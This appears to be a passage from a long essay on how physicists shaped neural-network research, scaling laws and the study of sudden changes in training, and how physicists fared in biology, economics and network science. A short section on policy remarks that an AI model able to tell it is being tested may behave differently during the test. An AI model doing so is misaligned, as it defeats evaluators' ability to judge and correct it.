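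Others had connected neurons with magnets before Hopfield. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) cites work of this kind from the 1950s onwards, including papers by Shun-ichi Amari and William Little in the 1970s. Bialek (2024) writes in *Moving boundaries* that Hopfield made progress "by taking a step backward". Earlier researchers had allowed any weights, but Hopfield considered only symmetric ones, for which an energy exists. This made the model less realistic, because real connections between neurons are not symmetric, but much easier to understand.

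Physicists could then apply methods they already had. Hopfield's simulations showed that a network of N neurons could hold about 0.15N random patterns before recall became unreliable. Specialists in spin glasses later calculated the limit and found that it is a phase transition, a sudden change like the freezing of water. The network recalls patterns almost perfectly up to the limit and loses them beyond it.

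### What the 2024 prize recognised

In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton for discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hinton had started in experimental psychology before moving to AI, but his Boltzmann machine of the 1980s used Hopfield's energy together with a formula from nineteenth-century physics. The formula gives each state a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T plays the role of temperature, so low-energy states are the most likely. The machine learns weights that make the training examples likely and can then generate new examples that resemble them.

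The Boltzmann machine was at first too slow for much practical use, because each step of learning required long simulations. Researchers had found networks with many layers very difficult to train, but Hinton later used a simplified version of the machine to train them one layer at a time. Other methods then replaced this method, as the Nobel Committee for Physics acknowledges.

Today's language models are a different kind of network from Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines. Engineers train them with backpropagation, a procedure for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. Hinton, the psychologist David Rumelhart and the computer scientist Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it could train networks to do tasks that simpler networks could not. Backpropagation is an application of calculus and owes little to the physics of magnets. The prize is therefore good evidence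 that ideas from physics helped neural networks develop when few people believed in them, but weaker evidence that understanding a chatbot requires physics.

### The scaling laws of 2020

Kaplan's contribution has more to do with chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it. To calculate the loss, they took the probability that the model had given to each token that actually came next, and averaged the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. When a model has plenty of data and trains for long enough, the loss depends on its size in this way:

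L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word order. N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, so the loss falls by 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a billion parameters and 1.99 for ten billion, so the probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 9% to about 14%. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

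Kaplan and colleagues got the exponent by fitting measurements rather than deriving it from a theory. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed the same curve throughout. The shape of the network made little difference, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The researchers compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules. They hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath this "thermodynamics", a theory of the parts that would explain the behaviour of the whole.

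Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found power laws relating a model's performance to the amount of data. Their own work covered a much wider range and turned the laws into advice on how to use a given amount of computing power. A company with ten times as much computing power can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as computing power raised to the power 0.73, so the model should be about 5.4 times larger and the amount of text should only about double.

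### How Chinchilla corrected the advice

OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models followed this advice. They were very large, but most of them trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then tested the advice by training more than 400 models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Both then grow as the square root of computing power, so with ten times the computing power, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times as much text.

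One of their three methods shows where the square root comes from. They wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little text, where D is the number of tokens. Total computing is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed amount of it, a larger model must train on less text. The best N grows as total computing raised to the power β/(α + β). If the two extra losses shrink at the same rate, α equals β and the exponent is one half. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best number of tokens per parameter is then nearly constant, at about 20.

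Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion on a model called Chinchilla. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing for training, but had only 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and, being smaller, needed less computing to run. Others have since confirmed that size and data should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though the best ratio between them depends on the quality of the text.

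Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference between the two studies mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far the training program moves the weights at each step. Engineers usually lower it gradually, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, however long its training lasted. This explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the method step by step, analysing more than 900 training runs. On one of their two collections of text, they got these exponents:

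| Method | Exponent | Growth in the best model size for 10 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 method | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Also count the cost of the network's last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Keep the learning rate constant, but tune it and other settings for each model size | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

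The table starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had reached that figure by correcting for one of these problems, the amount of text a model processes between updates. The warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, had the same length for every model in 2020. For the smallest models, it lasted about as long as the best training run should have. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warmup, which made it look as if large models needed relatively little.

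The most instructive error concerns the last layer, which turns the network's activity into probabilities for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary parameters out of their count because this made models with different numbers of layers fall on a single curve. Physicists often look for a variable that simplifies the data like this. But Kaplan and colleagues also left out the compute used by the last layer. This understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which changed the slope of the line they fitted.

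### Faster progress since early 2026

A scaling law holds only as long as the training methods stay roughly the same. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Two days later, the research organisation METR analysed the figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

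Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. In the 2020 paper, each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about 11%, so each cut is smaller than the last. If computing had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow 4⁷-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast with the same methods. No company can do that, so something else must have changed.

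OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing power within a few months. This fits the data, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Part of the jump could also be a flaw in the measurements, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small sample of its own code, and it had changed how its models divide text into tokens.

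All of these explanations are compatible with the power law, because better methods can move a model onto a lower curve with the same shape. Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, says such improvements have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. A physicist can use the laws to predict what more computing will do for a given method, but not when somebody will invent a better one.

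A model's abilities are also hard to predict from its loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

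### Physicists and sudden changes in training

Physicists have long studied sudden changes in matter, and some now study similar changes in neural networks. Sudden changes in a network are important for safety because a developer who tests a model just before it acquires a dangerous ability may conclude that it is harmless.

One example is grokking. Researchers at OpenAI found that a small network learning arithmetic could memorise every example it had seen but still get new sums wrong, then suddenly get them right after much more training. In 2022, Tegmark, Ziming Liu and other physicists at MIT offered an explanation using a simplified network. It turns each number into a point in space, adds the two points together, and reads the answer from the total. If the points are scattered at random, the total for 2 and 5 is unrelated to the total for 3 and 4, so the network has to memorise both.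 If the points are evenly spaced along a line, the two totals are the same, so a network that has learned that 2 + 5 = 7 also gets 3 + 4 right.

Liu and his colleagues mapped when this happens, using a diagram modelled on those that show the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. Depending on the training settings, their networks learned the general rule at once, learned it after a delay, only memorised the examples, or failed to learn even those. The delay was therefore partly due to badly chosen settings. The result is clear for a very small network, but it does not imply that dangerous abilities will appear suddenly in a large one.

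Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more general reason to expect sudden changes. The research group Timaeus, which includes both mathematicians and people with a background in physics, applies it to AI safety. The theory compares possible solutions to a learning problem by a quantity that physicists would recognise as a free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

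Here n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss. The number λ measures how precisely the weights must be set for the solution to work. For example, if the loss near a solution is w⁴, it stays below 0.0001 for any w between −0.1 and 0.1. If the loss is w², w must be between −0.01 and 0.01 to stay below the same limit. The first solution has a smaller λ and takes up more of the space of possible weights, so a learner is more likely to find it by chance.

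The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. Suppose that a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one but a λ that is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution's extra loss adds 10 to F, but its smaller λ reduces F by 69, so the learner prefers it. Above about 9,100 examples, the accurate solution has the lower F. The preferred solution switches at that point without any abrupt change in the data. Water freezes for a similar reason, when the lower energy of ice begins to outweigh the greater disorder of the liquid.

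The formula describes an ideal learner that considers all possible weights in proportion to how well they explain the data. Real training adjusts the weights in small steps and can get stuck in the crude solution long after the accurate one has become better, so researchers have to check in each case whether the predicted change occurs.

### The skills that transfer

This work drew on several skills that physicists practise: estimating quantities, building simplified models, reasoning about scale, and checking where a theory must fail.

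Estimation is the easiest skill to carry over. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training a model takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four more operations per parameter. For Gopher, this gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, about an eighth below the 5.8 × 10²³ that DeepMind reports. An outsider can therefore estimate the scale of a company's training run from two numbers. Hopfield made a similar estimate for his network by treating interference from other memories as random noise. He calculated a 40% chance that a network of 100 neurons storing 10 patterns would hold a given pattern without errors, and his simulations gave about 60%. That is close enough to show that interference between memories was the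 main cause of errors.

Simplified models are riskier, because the modeller has to know which details are safe to leave out. Hopfield tested his by putting some of them back. When he made the weights in a small network asymmetric, it still usually settled into a stable state. When he reduced every weight to plus or minus one, the network lost only about a third of its memory capacity. He later replaced the on-off neurons with ones whose activity varied continuously, and the main results still held.

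Kaplan and colleagues made similar checks, but one check covered the wrong case. They found that the learning-rate schedule hardly mattered for models that had finished learning. But they advised companies to stop training well before that point, and for models stopped early, the length of the warmup turned out to matter a great deal. Any physicist would understand this mistake once someone pointed it out, but spotting it takes experience training networks.

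Reasoning about scale is powerful because a formula fitted to small experiments can guide large ones. But the effect of a small error in an exponent grows the further the formula is extrapolated. For a thousand times more computing, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommends a model about 155 times larger, while the Chinchilla paper recommends one about 32 times larger.

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the point at which their laws would break down. Their law for computing power predicted that the loss would keep falling in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.050. But they also advised increasing the amount of text only slowly, and under their law for data, the loss could then fall no faster than about computing power to the −0.03. The two predictions would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a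 factor of ten. The team suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there.

The check was useful, but its interpretation was doubtful. Chinchilla's training used about two thirds of that amount of computing, and models have kept improving far beyond it. If the amount of text grows as the square root of computing, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, the 2020 law for data lets the loss fall as computing to the power −0.048, and the contradiction almost disappears. The contradiction probably arose because the 2020 advice on how much text to use was wrong, not because language models have a limit there.

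### Strategic agents, institutions and policy

Physics does not prepare people for systems that change their behavior when they are measured or regulated. An AI company that faces a limit on one number will look for ways to build more capable models without changing that number, and an AI model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently during the test.

In the recent debate about loss, for example, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, which no company would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the loss does not capture and which brings its own safety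 problems. Another is that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan helped make loss the field's standard measure, but his objections are about incentives, which power laws do not describe.

The proposal also requires comparable figures, but companies divide text into tokens in different ways. If one model uses 1.4 tokens per word and has a loss of 2.0 per token, and another uses one token per word and has a loss of 2.8, the two predict text equally well. Measuring the loss per word would solve this, but someone would also have to choose the text, keep it secret so that nobody could train on it, and inspect models that companies regard as trade secrets. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Lawyers, auditors and regulators have more practice with these institutional problems than physicists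 do.

Physics cannot settle whether to have a limit at all, because that is a policy question, like Tyson's treaty. Estimating Tegmark's Compton constant also takes more than calculation, since a company's chance of keeping control depends on the choices of people and machines that may be working against it.

A physicist can still learn economics or law. Kaplan now discusses incentives competently after years of helping to run an AI company, but he did not learn to do so from theoretical physics.

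### How much of the skill comes from physics?

Hopfield would have denied that he changed fields. He told Bialek, "I kept doing the same things and the fields moved past me." Both his parents were physicists, and he thought of physics as an attitude rather than a subject. Condensed Concepts' *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024) quotes him as saying that one should be able to take anything apart, work out how the pieces are related, and understand quantitatively how it behaves. On this view, studying a neural network can be physics.

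But the attitude was not enough without knowledge of the field. By 1982 Hopfield had spent years on biological problems, and the biologist Francis Schmitt had recruited him to a neuroscience programme because he wanted a physicist in it, according to *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*. Bialek, a physicist who works on biology, thinks that only someone who knew the facts about neurons intimately could have chosen so well which ones to ignore. It is also hard to choose a good problem in a field one doesn't know, and the slides for Hopfield's Nobel lecture, *Physics is a point of view* (Hopfield, 2025), describe the choice of problems as the main thing that determines what a scientist accomplishes.

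Kaplan got results sooner. The 2020 paper still lists him at both OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, where he was a physics professor. But he had colleagues who knew how to train language models. The paper credits him and McCandlish with leading the research, and others with building the efficient software and preparing the training text. A physicist without such colleagues could have had the same idea but been unable to test it.

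People with other backgrounds did comparable work. Hinton came from psychology, and earlier researchers had already found power laws in machine learning. The errors of 2020 were also mostly practical ones, and people with long experience of training networks found them. Physics seems to have helped most by leading people to look for a simple law across many orders of magnitude, while getting the law right seems to have depended mostly on experience with AI.

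Success stories probably exaggerate the value of a physics degree. We hear about Hopfield and Kaplan because they succeeded, and rarely about physicists who joined AI companies and achieved little. Physics departments also select students who are good at mathematics, so some of their graduates' success may be due to ability they had before they studied physics. To separate the effect of training from that of ability, an employer could compare physicists with mathematicians and computer scientists who did equally well on the same tests and joined at the same time. Unless Anthropic publishes the hiring statistics Amodei mentioned, outsiders can't tell whether it made such a comparison.

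The advantage may also be shrinking. In 2020, researchers had measured so little that a newcomer could discover an important regularity by plotting loss against size on logarithmic scales. By 2024, Porian and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find out why two such plots gave conflicting results. A physicist who enters the field now has more to learn before habits from physics help much.

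## What happened when physicists entered biology, economics and social science

Physicists moved into other sciences long before any of them trained a language model, so we can now see how much of their work lasted. Max Delbrück helped found molecular biology. The astronomer Fred Hoyle wrongly accused a museum of owning a forged fossil. Physicists who studied markets and networks had more mixed results.

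### Schrödinger and the gene

Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, gave lectures in Dublin in 1943 and published them the next year as *What Is Life?* He wanted to know how a gene could pass unchanged through many generations even though heat constantly jostles its atoms.

*Answering Schrödinger's "What Is Life?"* sets out Schrödinger's reasoning about the gene. Laws such as those of diffusion look exact only because they describe averages over huge numbers of atoms. In a group of n atoms, random deviations are typically about 1/√n of the total, which is negligible for a drop of milk but about 3% for a thousand atoms. Experiments that caused mutations with X-rays suggested that a gene had only about a thousand atoms. That was too few for averaging to keep a gene accurate, so Schrödinger concluded that it must be a molecule, whose bonds hold its atoms in place.

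According to quantum mechanics, such a molecule cannot drift gradually into a new arrangement. It has to jump, and the jump takes a certain energy W. The average wait before heat supplies that energy is about

t = τ e^(W/kT)

Here τ is the time of one atomic vibration, roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and kT is the typical energy of heat motion. The wait is about a tenth of a second if W is 30 times kT, and about 36,000 years if W is 60 times kT. Fairly ordinary chemical bonds can therefore make a gene last.

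The molecule also had to carry information, which a crystal like quartz cannot do because it repeats one small pattern. Schrödinger proposed an "aperiodic crystal", ordered but not repetitive, that contained a "code-script" for the whole organism. A few kinds of symbol would be enough, as in Morse code, where dots and dashes in groups of up to four give 30 different signs (2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

On 12 August 1953, a few months after Francis Crick and James Watson announced the structure of DNA, Crick wrote to Schrödinger that the book had influenced them both, in a letter quoted in *Schrödinger's What is Life?* It was a birthday letter, so Crick may have been polite, but Watson also said that the book had turned him towards the gene. *Molecular Biology* reports that some historians suspect molecular biologists of claiming famous founders for their new field. The usual list of people the book inspired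 even includes Delbrück, who had been working on genes for a decade before it came out.

Max Perutz, who ran the Cambridge laboratory where Crick later worked, was much harsher. He wrote in Nature in 1987 that what was true in the book was not original, and that most of what was original was known to be false even when the book was written. The first criticism is largely fair. Schrödinger took his account of the gene's stability from a 1935 paper by Delbrück, the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer, though he credited Delbrück.

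The book also contained mistakes. Schrödinger put the number of atoms in a gene at about a thousand, but a gene of a thousand base pairs has more than 60,000. He suspected that life involved undiscovered laws of physics, much as Penrose now suspects of the mind, but biologists have needed only ordinary chemistry. As *The Roots of Bioinformatics* explains, he also thought chromosomes were both the script and the machinery that carries it out, but other molecules read the DNA and do the building.

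Perutz was too hard on Schrödinger's code-script, however. *Molecular Biology* quotes the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar, who credits Schrödinger with introducing the idea of a genetic code well before 1953. *The power of theory in the life sciences* points out that Schrödinger had no new biological data but still influenced the experiments that followed. He gave physicists a question they could work on, and many of them wanted one after years of war research.

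### Delbrück learns to handle viruses

Delbrück was a theoretical physicist when he heard Niels Bohr suggest in 1932 that the study of life might lead to a paradox like the one about light, which behaves both as a wave and as particles. He went to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 to study fruit fly genetics but soon joined Emory Ellis, a biochemist who was already working with phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Phages suit a physicist because they are simple, multiply within an hour, and are easy to count from the holes they make in a layer of bacteria. Ellis and Delbrück found that an infected bacterium releases no new phages for about half an hour, then bursts and releases dozens.

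*Historical Highlight* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) describes Delbrück's best-known experiment, which he did in 1943 with Salvador Luria, who had trained as a doctor. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria usually survive, and their descendants are resistant. Either contact with the phages had made the survivors resistant, or random mutations had already done so.

Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures, exposed each to phages and counted the survivors. If contact with the phages causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the variance of the counts should equal their mean. If the mutations happen before contact, the number of survivors depends on how early they happen. A mutation in the last division before the test leaves one or two resistant bacteria, but a mutation ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures should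 then have few survivors, and an occasional culture should have a great many.

In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors and one had 107. The mean was about 11, and the variance was more than 60 times the mean. If contact caused resistance, the chance of finding no survivors in any given culture would have been about 1 in 85,000. Repeated samples from a single culture varied only as much as expected by chance, so the counting method did not cause the large differences between cultures.

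The result surprised many bacteriologists. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* describes their field before then as "The Last Stronghold of Lamarckism", the belief that organisms acquire useful traits in response to their surroundings and pass them on. The choice of strain was also lucky. Greenspan and Kukan note that another strain might have given results that were harder to interpret, because some bacteria have since turned out to acquire resistance on contact with a virus, by storing pieces of its DNA.

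Delbrück never found Bohr's paradox. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1969 for the experiments, which did not depend on it. From 1945 he also helped other physicists retrain through a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, where they learned to work with phages.

### Hoyle and the feathered fossil

Hoyle had helped to work out how stars make the chemical elements. In 1985 he and another astronomer, Chandra Wickramasinghe, claimed in the British Journal of Photography that London's specimen of *Archaeopteryx* was a fake. The animal lived about 150 million years ago and had the feathers of a bird but the teeth and long bony tail of a dinosaur. According to Durant's summary in *It's a Fake, It's Genuine, You Decide*, they alleged that somebody had spread a paste of powdered limestone on an ordinary dinosaur fossil and pressed feathers into it.

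The rock had split into two slabs, with the fossil on one and its impression on the other. Alan Charig and his colleagues at the museum looked at the feathered areas of both under a microscope. According to their abstract, which Science Frontiers reprints, they found no layer of cement, and the hairline cracks and dendrites (branching mineral growths) on the two slabs matched exactly. Paste added by a forger would have covered the cracks. BBC News' *Archaeopteryx* adds that the cracks were not visible in the photographs used to support the accusation.

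According to Scientific American's *Alien viruses from outer space and the great Archaeopteryx forgery*, Charig and his colleagues also showed that the supposedly suspicious details were natural features of the rock or the results of decades of work on the specimen. A palaeontologist could have told Hoyle this before he published. There were also other specimens. TalkOrigins' *Claim CC351* counts nine, found at different times and places, at least six of them with clear feathers.

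The museum published its rebuttal in Science in May 1986. Hoyle and Wickramasinghe then repeated the accusation in a book for general readers, and the claim remains popular among creationists.

### The tails of price changes

No physicist who entered economics made a mistake as plain as Hoyle's, and physicists had better reason to enter the field. Large price changes are much more common than the bell curve predicts, and physicists have long experience with such distributions. They created econophysics, which studies economies with the methods of statistical physics. Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, traces it to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who proposed in 1963 that price changes follow stable laws with tails so heavy that the variance is infinite.

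Physicists helped to show that Mandelbrot's proposal was wrong in detail. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* analysed every trade in three American stock markets in 1994 and 1995. For large x, the chance of a price change bigger than x fell roughly as 1/x³, so a change twice as large was about eight times rarer. On a bell curve, a change of ten standard deviations is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer than a change of five. An exponent of 3 implies a finite variance, whereas Mandelbrot's stable laws have exponents below 2 and therefore infinite variance.

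Financial returns do have heavy tails, but calling the cubic exponent a "law" was premature. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) reviews many cases in which the exponent is not 3 or the tail does not follow a power law, and concludes that the cubic exponent is not universal.

In 2006 the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, who had supported econophysics, criticised it in "Worrying trends in econophysics". They complained that physicists ignored earlier work in economics, resisted rigorous statistics and expected to find universal laws. They also objected to models in which people exchange money at random, as molecules of a gas exchange energy when they collide. These models fix the total amount of money, but real economies produce new goods and incomes, and banks create money when they lend.

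In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley conceded much of this. He called the conservation of money a silly assumption and agreed that physicists had expected universal exponents without good reason, since the exponents for price changes range from roughly 2 to 7. But he rejected the proposed remedy. He wrote that physicists were safer ignoring economics textbooks and should study past economics mainly to avoid repeating its mistakes. He also distrusted economists' statistics, because he thought economists chose a model first and then forced the data to fit it.

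Some economic models deserve this criticism, but their flaws don't justify ignoring the statistical tests that their supporters use. McCauley himself warned that it is too easy to fit many different models to limited data, and formal tests are one of the few ways to guard against that.

Di Matteo and Aste (2007), in *No Worries*, were more relaxed. They expected a healthy scientific community to discard bad work without strict screening in advance. But they admitted that no university had a chair of econophysics, so physicists had to do it on the side, and some of the results were amateurish. Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, found that the field had added important knowledge but still had little influence on economists or policy makers, partly because econophysicists still neglected the economics literature and used weak statistics.

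A later quarrel shows this neglect from the other side. Suppose a coin toss either raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average result is a gain of 5%, but one win and one loss leave you with 90% of what you had (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). The physicist Ole Peters argues that economics has confused these two ways of averaging. His arithmetic is right, but Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that the value of wealth to a person grows as its logarithm, and someone with such preferences would already refuse the bet. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), by an economist who has published in physics journals, welcomes physicists' work on power laws but accuses Peters and a few others of attacking economics without proper training. "Pseudoscience" is too strong for a correct calculation, but a critic of a field needs to show that its existing theory gets the answer wrong.

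### Are most networks scale-free?

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made a much broader claim about networks, whose nodes might be web pages or people. In three very different networks, they found that the share of nodes with k links fell roughly as a power of k, so a few nodes had far more links than most. They called such networks scale-free and explained them by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

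Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) explains why the idea that networks follow power laws attracted physicists so strongly. In the 1960s and 1970s, physicists found that power laws described phase transitions in many unrelated materials, and Kenneth Wilson won a Nobel Prize for the theory. It was natural to hope that networks would be equally uniform.

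But others had already discovered both the power laws and preferential attachment, as Holme (2019) points out in *Rare and everywhere*. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who had first trained as a physicist, had described them in citations between scientific papers. Exceptions to the power laws were also known early. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a 2003 review, lists the electric power grid and railway networks among those whose degrees follow an exponential distribution instead.

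Researchers usually identified a power law by plotting their data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and a line fitted to the histogram gave 1.5. Their own procedure, which gave 2.49, has three steps:

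1. Find the exponent that makes the data most probable, and the point above which the power law begins.
2. Check whether the data fit that power law about as well as artificial data drawn from it would.
3. Check whether some other distribution fits better.

In "Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" (2009), Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman tested 24 data sets that people had thought followed power laws. They ruled out a power law for seven, including the fortunes of the richest Americans and the number of links to websites. The other seventeen were consistent with a power law, but the evidence was convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. For most of the rest, a log-normal distribution, which arises when many random factors multiply together, was also plausible. Newman is a physicist, so part of the correction came from inside physics.

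In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% met their strictest standard for being scale-free, and 49% did not meet even the weakest. A log-normal distribution fitted better than a power law in 48% of cases and worse in 12%, and neither fitted clearly better in the rest. No social network was more than weakly scale-free.

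Barabási answered the preprint in March 2018 with a commentary, *Love is All You Need*, that identified a serious flaw in the classification. Broido and Clauset had split complicated networks into simpler ones, sometimes hundreds, and placed a network in the top category only if at least 90% of these passed. A citation network would fail because the number of citations papers receive follows a power law but the number of references they contain does not. Even the networks that Broido and Clauset had generated by preferential attachment never reached the top category. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how common scale-free networks are.

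Barabási's other, weaker defence was that a pure power law appears only in idealised models, and that real networks should show corrections, such as a cutoff at high degrees. Expecting otherwise, he wrote, is like dropping a feather and concluding that Newton was wrong about gravity. He pointed out that a power law with a cutoff fitted about half of the networks better than a pure one. But Broido and Clauset explain that the formula with a cutoff includes the pure power law as a special case, so it can never fit worse. Physicists can also measure air resistance separately and predict how the feather will fall, but if a theory of networks allows cutoffs, logarithmic corrections and several other shapes, data on degrees alone can hardly refute it. Barabási does suggest a better test, which is to record when each link appears and check whether new links are more likely to attach to well-connected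 nodes.

The exact shape may not matter much in practice. In a simple model of an epidemic, a disease can spread widely if its transmission rate, relative to the rate of recovery, exceeds the mean degree (the number of contacts a person has) divided by the mean of the squared degrees. If everyone has 10 contacts, this threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. If 99% of people have 5 contacts and 1% have 505, the mean is still 10, but the mean square is 2,575, so the threshold falls to about 0.004. The few people with very many contacts cause this drop, even though the example contains no power law. This supports Barabási's point that highly unequal degrees matter more than a perfect fit, but it also makes universal power laws less important than physicists first thought.

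The dispute continues partly because the two sides mean different things by "scale-free". Holme describes one camp that considers what a network would become if it grew forever, and another that considers the finite network we can measure. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) used a looser but still rigorous definition that concerns only the far tail, and found that scale-free networks were not nearly so rare. The tests are still under examination, and *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) identifies a bias in how they set the start of the tail.

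### What separated success from failure

| Case | Training in the new field | Help from specialists | Could data refute it? | Use of earlier work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delbrück on phages | Years in the laboratory | Ellis, then Luria | Yes, quickly | Good | Held up |
| Schrödinger on genes | None | Little | Not at first | Borrowed from Delbrück | Useful idea, several errors |
| Hoyle on the fossil | None | None | Yes, but he rejected the data | Poor | Wrong |
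| Cubic law of prices | Little | Later | Yes | Mixed | Heavy tails held up, one exponent did not |
| Scale-free networks | Little at first | Varied | Only with better tests | Poor at first | Unequal degrees held up, universality is doubtful |

Delbrück had every advantage listed in the table, while Hoyle had almost none. Having data that could refute the claim seems to have mattered most, but somebody also had to test the claim properly, and the claimant had to accept the result. The claim about networks lasted so long because almost any heavy-tailed data pass the straight-line test. Training and local colleagues help mainly because they teach a newcomer what would count against an idea, such as a hairline crack that runs through both halves of a fossil.

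Schrödinger does not fit this pattern well. He did no experiments and never retrained, yet few books by outsiders have done more for biology than his. George Gamow, one of the physicists behind the Big Bang theory, had a similar effect. He wrote to Watson and Crick in 1953 and soon proposed a code by which DNA might specify proteins. Neighbouring code words overlapped in his scheme, so many pairs of amino acids could not have occurred side by side. Biologists soon rejected it because known proteins contained such pairs. But Gamow had asked the right question, and biochemists began to answer it by experiment in 1961. An outsider's question can be valuable even if his answer is wrong, provided that people with the necessary skills take it up. But anyone who simply believed Schrödinger or Gamow would have learned several false things about genes.

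A more recent success is a clearer exception to the need for retraining. Physicists had long argued over how far a large order moves the price of a stock. Many thought the movement grows as the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Others expected the exponent to differ between stocks. For *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), Sato and Kanazawa of Kyoto University's physics department obtained records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years.

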